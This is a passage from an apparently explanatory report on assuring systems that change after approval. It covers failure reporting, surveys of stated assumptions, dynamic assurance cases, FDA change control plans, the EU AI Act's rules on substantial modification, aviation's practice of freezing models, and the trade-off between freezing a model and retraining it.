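The reports also can't show how often adaptation fails. Cloudflare's bot file changes 288 times a day, or about 105,000 times a year, but the post-mortem covers one bad episode and doesn't include a count of earlier files that caused smaller faults. Companies publish mainly their largest failures, and the list kept by AWS contains only seven summaries from August 2019 to October 2025. Operators may also regard the numbers as secret. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing at which Waymo did not give its count of stalled cars, which it disclosed three weeks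 later. Even a complete list of failures that followed a change wouldn't show that change makes failure more likely. Showing that would require a comparison with similar systems that stayed the same, some of which fail because they didn't adapt.

Failures that adaptation prevents are even harder to count, because usually nothing visible happens. In the X-15 programme, though, technicians on the ground found eight failed electronic components that had made no difference in flight, in addition to the faults that had affected performance. When one of the MH-96's two channels failed, the adaptive gain in the other could rise to compensate, and duplicate circuits also helped. The 1971 report doesn't separate the two effects, so it's unclear how many of the eight failures were harmless because of adaptation.

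AWS could have measured such a number, because after the outage it disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. If it recorded how often address records pointed to failed or overloaded machines before and during that period, the difference would show how many errors the automation normally prevents.

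## Surveys of practice and rules for systems that change after approval

Several of these incidents began with an assumption that nobody was checking, such as Cloudflare's assumption that a list would stay below 200 entries. Surveys of research papers and engineers give some idea of which assumptions people write down. Regulators decide what a maker must check when an approved system changes.

### Which assumptions papers state

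Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from their 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, and gave each assumption one or more labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the model, mainly how it simplifies the system and whether it matches the real machine, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. A robot can't avoid an obstacle it doesn't detect, so many safety proofs probably rely on unstated assumptions about good perception.

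One paper in the sample does give an exact sensing assumption, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. The warehouse robot's safety proof also needs an explicit limit on missing readings, because a single one delays the monitor's check by 0.1 s and makes the 1.5 m switching distance too short.

Many safety and robustness guarantees also hold only if the system starts in a declared set of states, and an update can restart a machine outside that set. For the robot that drifts along a shelf, the guarantee falls from 98.2% to 70% if the robot reboots 30 cm from the shelf instead of 1 m.

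Papers seldom state their assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how fast the output may change with the input. If a proof depends on an unstated limit, nobody will know to check whether the retrained network still meets it.

Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities for a guarantee that rests on data, one for the data set and one for the runs. For example, 95% of possible data sets might yield a system that is safe on at least 99% of its runs. The first probability applies each time a system retrains on fresh data, so a model retrained every week would miss the 99% target two or three times a year on average, even without drift.

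The survey has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They labelled the papers by hand, and their broad label for model simplifications may have included some assumptions about sensing. They left out security, real-time scheduling and human interaction, and excluded papers without clear guarantees. A paper may also omit an assumption for lack of space, so the counts don't show what engineers check on deployed machines.

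### What researchers and practitioners report

A second survey, *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), classified 186 studies from a largely different literature. Uncertainty about safety and specifications was most common, followed by uncertainty about the environment and the model. The usual remedies were runtime monitoring, robust or adaptive control, and probabilistic reasoning.

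The choice of journals and conferences probably influenced that ranking. A filter on venue and year removed 2,517 of the 2,726 records from the main database, and most of the remaining venues publish software engineering research. Researchers in that field tend to discuss uncertainty as a problem of requirements and testing, while control engineers discuss sensor noise and model error. One author also did the initial coding for each research question. The survey shows that researchers often propose runtime monitoring, but not how often anyone installs it.

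Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues surveyed researchers in two stages for *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021), with 54 participants in the first and 51 in the second. In the second stage, over 70%, or at least 36 people, said that engineers can build self-adaptive systems to cope with unanticipated change. Even in a random sample of that size, 36 people would be compatible with a true share of about 57% to 81%, and this sample was not random because all the respondents work on self-adaptation. The respondents also named open problems in systems with safety-critical requirements.

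The majority view is reasonable if coping includes stopping safely or giving a poorer service, but harder to defend if it means full recovery. Shojaei's spacecraft controller often failed to recover outside its training range, even from the kinds of faults its designer had anticipated.

*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2023), by Danny Weyns, Ilias Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, reports 184 valid survey responses from practitioners in 21 countries. Its typical examples are clouds that add computing capacity on demand and automatic server management, where a bad adaptation usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. In a preliminary report on the first 113 responses, 62 people (55%) had worked with a concrete self-adaptive system. Because the respondents were people who answered a questionnaire about self-adaptation, this figure doesn't show how many companies use it.

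There is less experience with safety-critical machines. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a 2024 workshop of 30 people, mostly academics, and conclude that how to assure autonomous systems remains unresolved. They think some useful techniques already exist but haven't become routine. One of their 11 case studies is a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its runtime monitors detected faults that the engineers injected, and hardware tests exposed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

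### An assurance case that changes with the system

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence such as a test report or a proof at the end of each branch.

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018) use a heating system as a small example in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. The claim that the system is safe depends on three others: that its control function is safe, that its monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. If an update made both functions read the same thermometer, each might still pass its own tests, but the independence claim would be false and the safety claim would no longer be supported.

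The ENTRUST method builds part of a system's assurance case before deployment, and the running system completes it. Before deployment, engineers collect evidence that the software platform and the adaptation loop work correctly. During operation, each time the system chooses a configuration, a program checks the options against a probabilistic model and adds the result to the case. One of the two trial systems was an unmanned underwater vehicle that changes its speed and switches its sensors on and off.

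Suppose the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 m it travels. Its sensor takes 5 readings a second, 90% of them accurate, and the vehicle moves at 2 m/s, so it gets 10 × 5 × 0.9/2 = 22.5 accurate readings per 10 m. If the sensor slows to 4 readings a second, the vehicle gets only 18, so the controller slows it to 1.8 m/s to bring the number back up to 20.

Then the water turns murky, and only 70% of readings are accurate. The sensor still takes 4 readings a second, so the controller changes nothing. The vehicle actually gets about 15.6 accurate readings per 10 m, but the assurance case looks complete until something raises an alarm. Rerunning the check doesn't help, because the program would use the old accuracy figure of 90% and reach the same answer. Engineers first need reference measurements that show which readings are wrong. With the figure updated to 70%,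 the controller would slow the vehicle to 1.4 m/s.

| Event | What loses its support | What still stands | Who can repair the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor slows down | The claim that the current speed is sufficient | The tests and proofs of the controller, and the 90% figure | The controller, automatically |
| A drift alarm reports murky water | The 90% figure, and with it the claim about speed | The tests and proofs of the controller | Engineers or a reference sensor, then the controller |
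| The maker updates the planning code | The tests and proofs of the controller | The 90% figure, and the check of the speed now in use | Engineers, by repeating the affected tests and proofs |

After the update in the last row, the current speed is still justified, but unverified code will choose the next one. ENTRUST automates the evidence that changes most often, but not the evidence that a controller update invalidates.

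The method also assumes that the vehicle and its requirements are correct, and leaves checking them to other assurance processes. The part of the argument that ENTRUST renews would not cover new sensor firmware.

Zheng and colleagues propose a related practice for machines with large neural networks. Engineers would document what each component assumes and delivers, and update the document's version number whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. When an assumption fails, the component should report its output as unknown or degraded. They still list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

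### Medical devices: approving the plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has waived this requirement for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised.

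FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers planned changes to devices that contain AI; the current edition is from August 2025. The plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2024 text covers updates that people make and updates that software installs automatically, which it calls continuous learning.

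The maker has to test each change as the protocol prescribes, and FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. The law also allows FDA to require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The ordinary rules apply to a change outside the plan. If a change is in the plan but the maker doesn't follow the protocol, the change will probably need a new submission. A maker that departs from an authorised plan risks seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

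Approving a specific list of changes respects the limit that Rice's theorem sets, since reviewers have to judge only a bounded family of updates.

Repeated testing is a harder problem. Suppose a plan requires a retrained model to detect at least 93% of the 400 diseased cases in a test set. A model whose true detection rate is 92% will pass about one test in four by luck. If training keeps producing such models and the device tests a new one each week on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes within eight weeks is about 90%. A plan can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by making the test stricter with each attempt, as the betting tests do for monitors.

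Small losses can also add up. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates can lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%. A fixed minimum prevents this. US law has a similar safeguard. When a maker compares a new device with one already on the market, it must use the version that FDA cleared or approved, not one changed later under a plan.

### The EU AI Act: changes foreseen at the start

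The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include some systems for recruitment and medicine. These systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the requirements. If a system later undergoes a "substantial modification", the Act treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

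Under the exception on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment.

These provisions don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). So there is no record yet of how assessors treat a system that keeps learning.

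CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines cases that the Act leaves unclear, such as an employer retraining a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications, or the tool's vendor replacing the underlying language model. CERRE is a European research centre on regulation, and the members that supported the project include Apple and Microsoft. Whether these changes count as substantial modifications depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later reviews by defining that assessment broadly. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

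A broad definition is safe only if the assessment covers the whole range it allows. For the robot's bounded braking estimate, a single proof can cover that range. A statement such as "the model will improve with new data" doesn't specify a range, so nobody can assess it in advance.

CERRE's hospital example shows a gap that remains even when every vendor complies. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them afterwards and uses looser alarm thresholds for patients with low scores. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan assessed in advance. Suppose this moves 50 of every 1,000 patients from high risk to low risk. The monitoring system, though unchanged, now applies looser thresholds to these patients, which its vendor validated for a different group. For the monitoring system this is relation drift, since the input "low risk" no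 longer implies the same chance of deterioration.

Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The definition of substantial modification covers only changes to the system, so if the patients change and the software doesn't, no new assessment follows. Providers then have to find any problem through monitoring, and finding relation drift requires data on outcomes.

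Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The Act sets no threshold for the strength of this feedback, such as the convergence condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved.

The warehouse robot would come under a different law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, explains that AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery regulation, and that the Commission must add equivalent high-risk requirements there. The 2026 regulation also narrows "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program that estimates braking distance to keep the robot clear of people would probably qualify, while one that only finds faster routes would not. That division suits a Simplex design, but new routes could take the robot past people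 more often and so trigger the fallback more.

### Aviation: learning stops before approval

The aviation authorities are stricter about learning in flight. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that engineers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and excludes learning during operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and treats their assurance as different problems. Neither document explains how to approve a model that learns in flight. Both are guidance, and the European agency proposed its first detailed specifications for AI only in November 2025.

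Under these positions a maker may retrain a model on the ground, but a new version is a change to an approved design and needs the usual approval. US rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as weight, reliability or operational characteristics. The European concept paper also expects applicants to record the data needed to keep assessing safety in service.

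A frozen model can still be part of a controller that adjusts itself. Many aircraft look up their control gains in a table according to speed and altitude. Engineers can analyse every entry in that table before the first flight. They could not do this for the X-15's MH-96, because it determined its gain during flight.

Freezing the software means that all flight hours between updates count as evidence for one version, but it does not address drift. New lighting or a worn camera may change the images that a frozen runway-recognition model receives. The approval then remains formally valid even though its assumption about the images no longer holds.

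### Freeze the model or let it adapt?

The first argument for freezing a system is that its tests, proofs and operating hours all describe the version now in use. Investigators can also rerun the exact version that failed, which is harder with a model like Cursor's, where a version may last five hours. People and other programs also get used to a fixed system. The hospital's alarm thresholds were right for the old risk scores, and the NF-15B pilots learned, without noticing, to compensate for a fault that stayed the same.

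Makers cannot freeze everything, because they have to repair security flaws. CERRE notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, defines substantial modification in a similar way, and that the test in draft guidance is whether an update creates new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely. A maker that freezes the model may therefore still have to justify changes to the software around it.

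The argument for adapting a model is that it can become less accurate even if it doesn't change. Whether adapting helps depends on how fast conditions drift and how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 5%, and drift adds 0.2 percentage points a month. If the maker freezes it for a year and then replaces it with a thoroughly checked version, the error averages 6.2%. Monthly retraining would keep the average near 5.1% if every update were sound. But suppose one retraining in 50 picks up faulty data that add 10 points to the error, and later retrainings inherit the fault until someone finds it. If finding it takes one month, the long-run average is about 5.3%, which is clearly better than freezing the model. If it takes six months, the average is about 6.2%, no better than freezing it.

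So whether to let a system adapt depends heavily on how soon the true outcomes arrive. The warehouse robot measures its braking at every stop, and an engineer can limit the estimate to a proved range, so it makes sense to let it adapt. A program that predicts which machine parts will fail next year should probably stay frozen between reviewed updates, because a bad retraining could go unnoticed for months. The averages also don't show how severe the errors are. Ten extra points of error might all fall on one group of patients, and a maker might reasonably accept slow drift to avoid that.

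Drift is sometimes slow, and its speed has to be measured. The hospital model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on records from before 2018 barely worsened on later ones, so frequent retraining would have added risk for little benefit. Where a machine's surroundings change faster, engineers can freeze only the fallback controller and the monitor's limits, as on the X-62A.

A maker can also run a retrained model alongside the frozen one without letting it act, and compare the two on the same cases. This catches faulty data before anyone depends on the new model, but it can't show how people would respond to the new model's decisions. For example, a bank model whose forecasts raise defaults would pass this trial, because no borrower would yet be paying an interest rate based on its forecasts.
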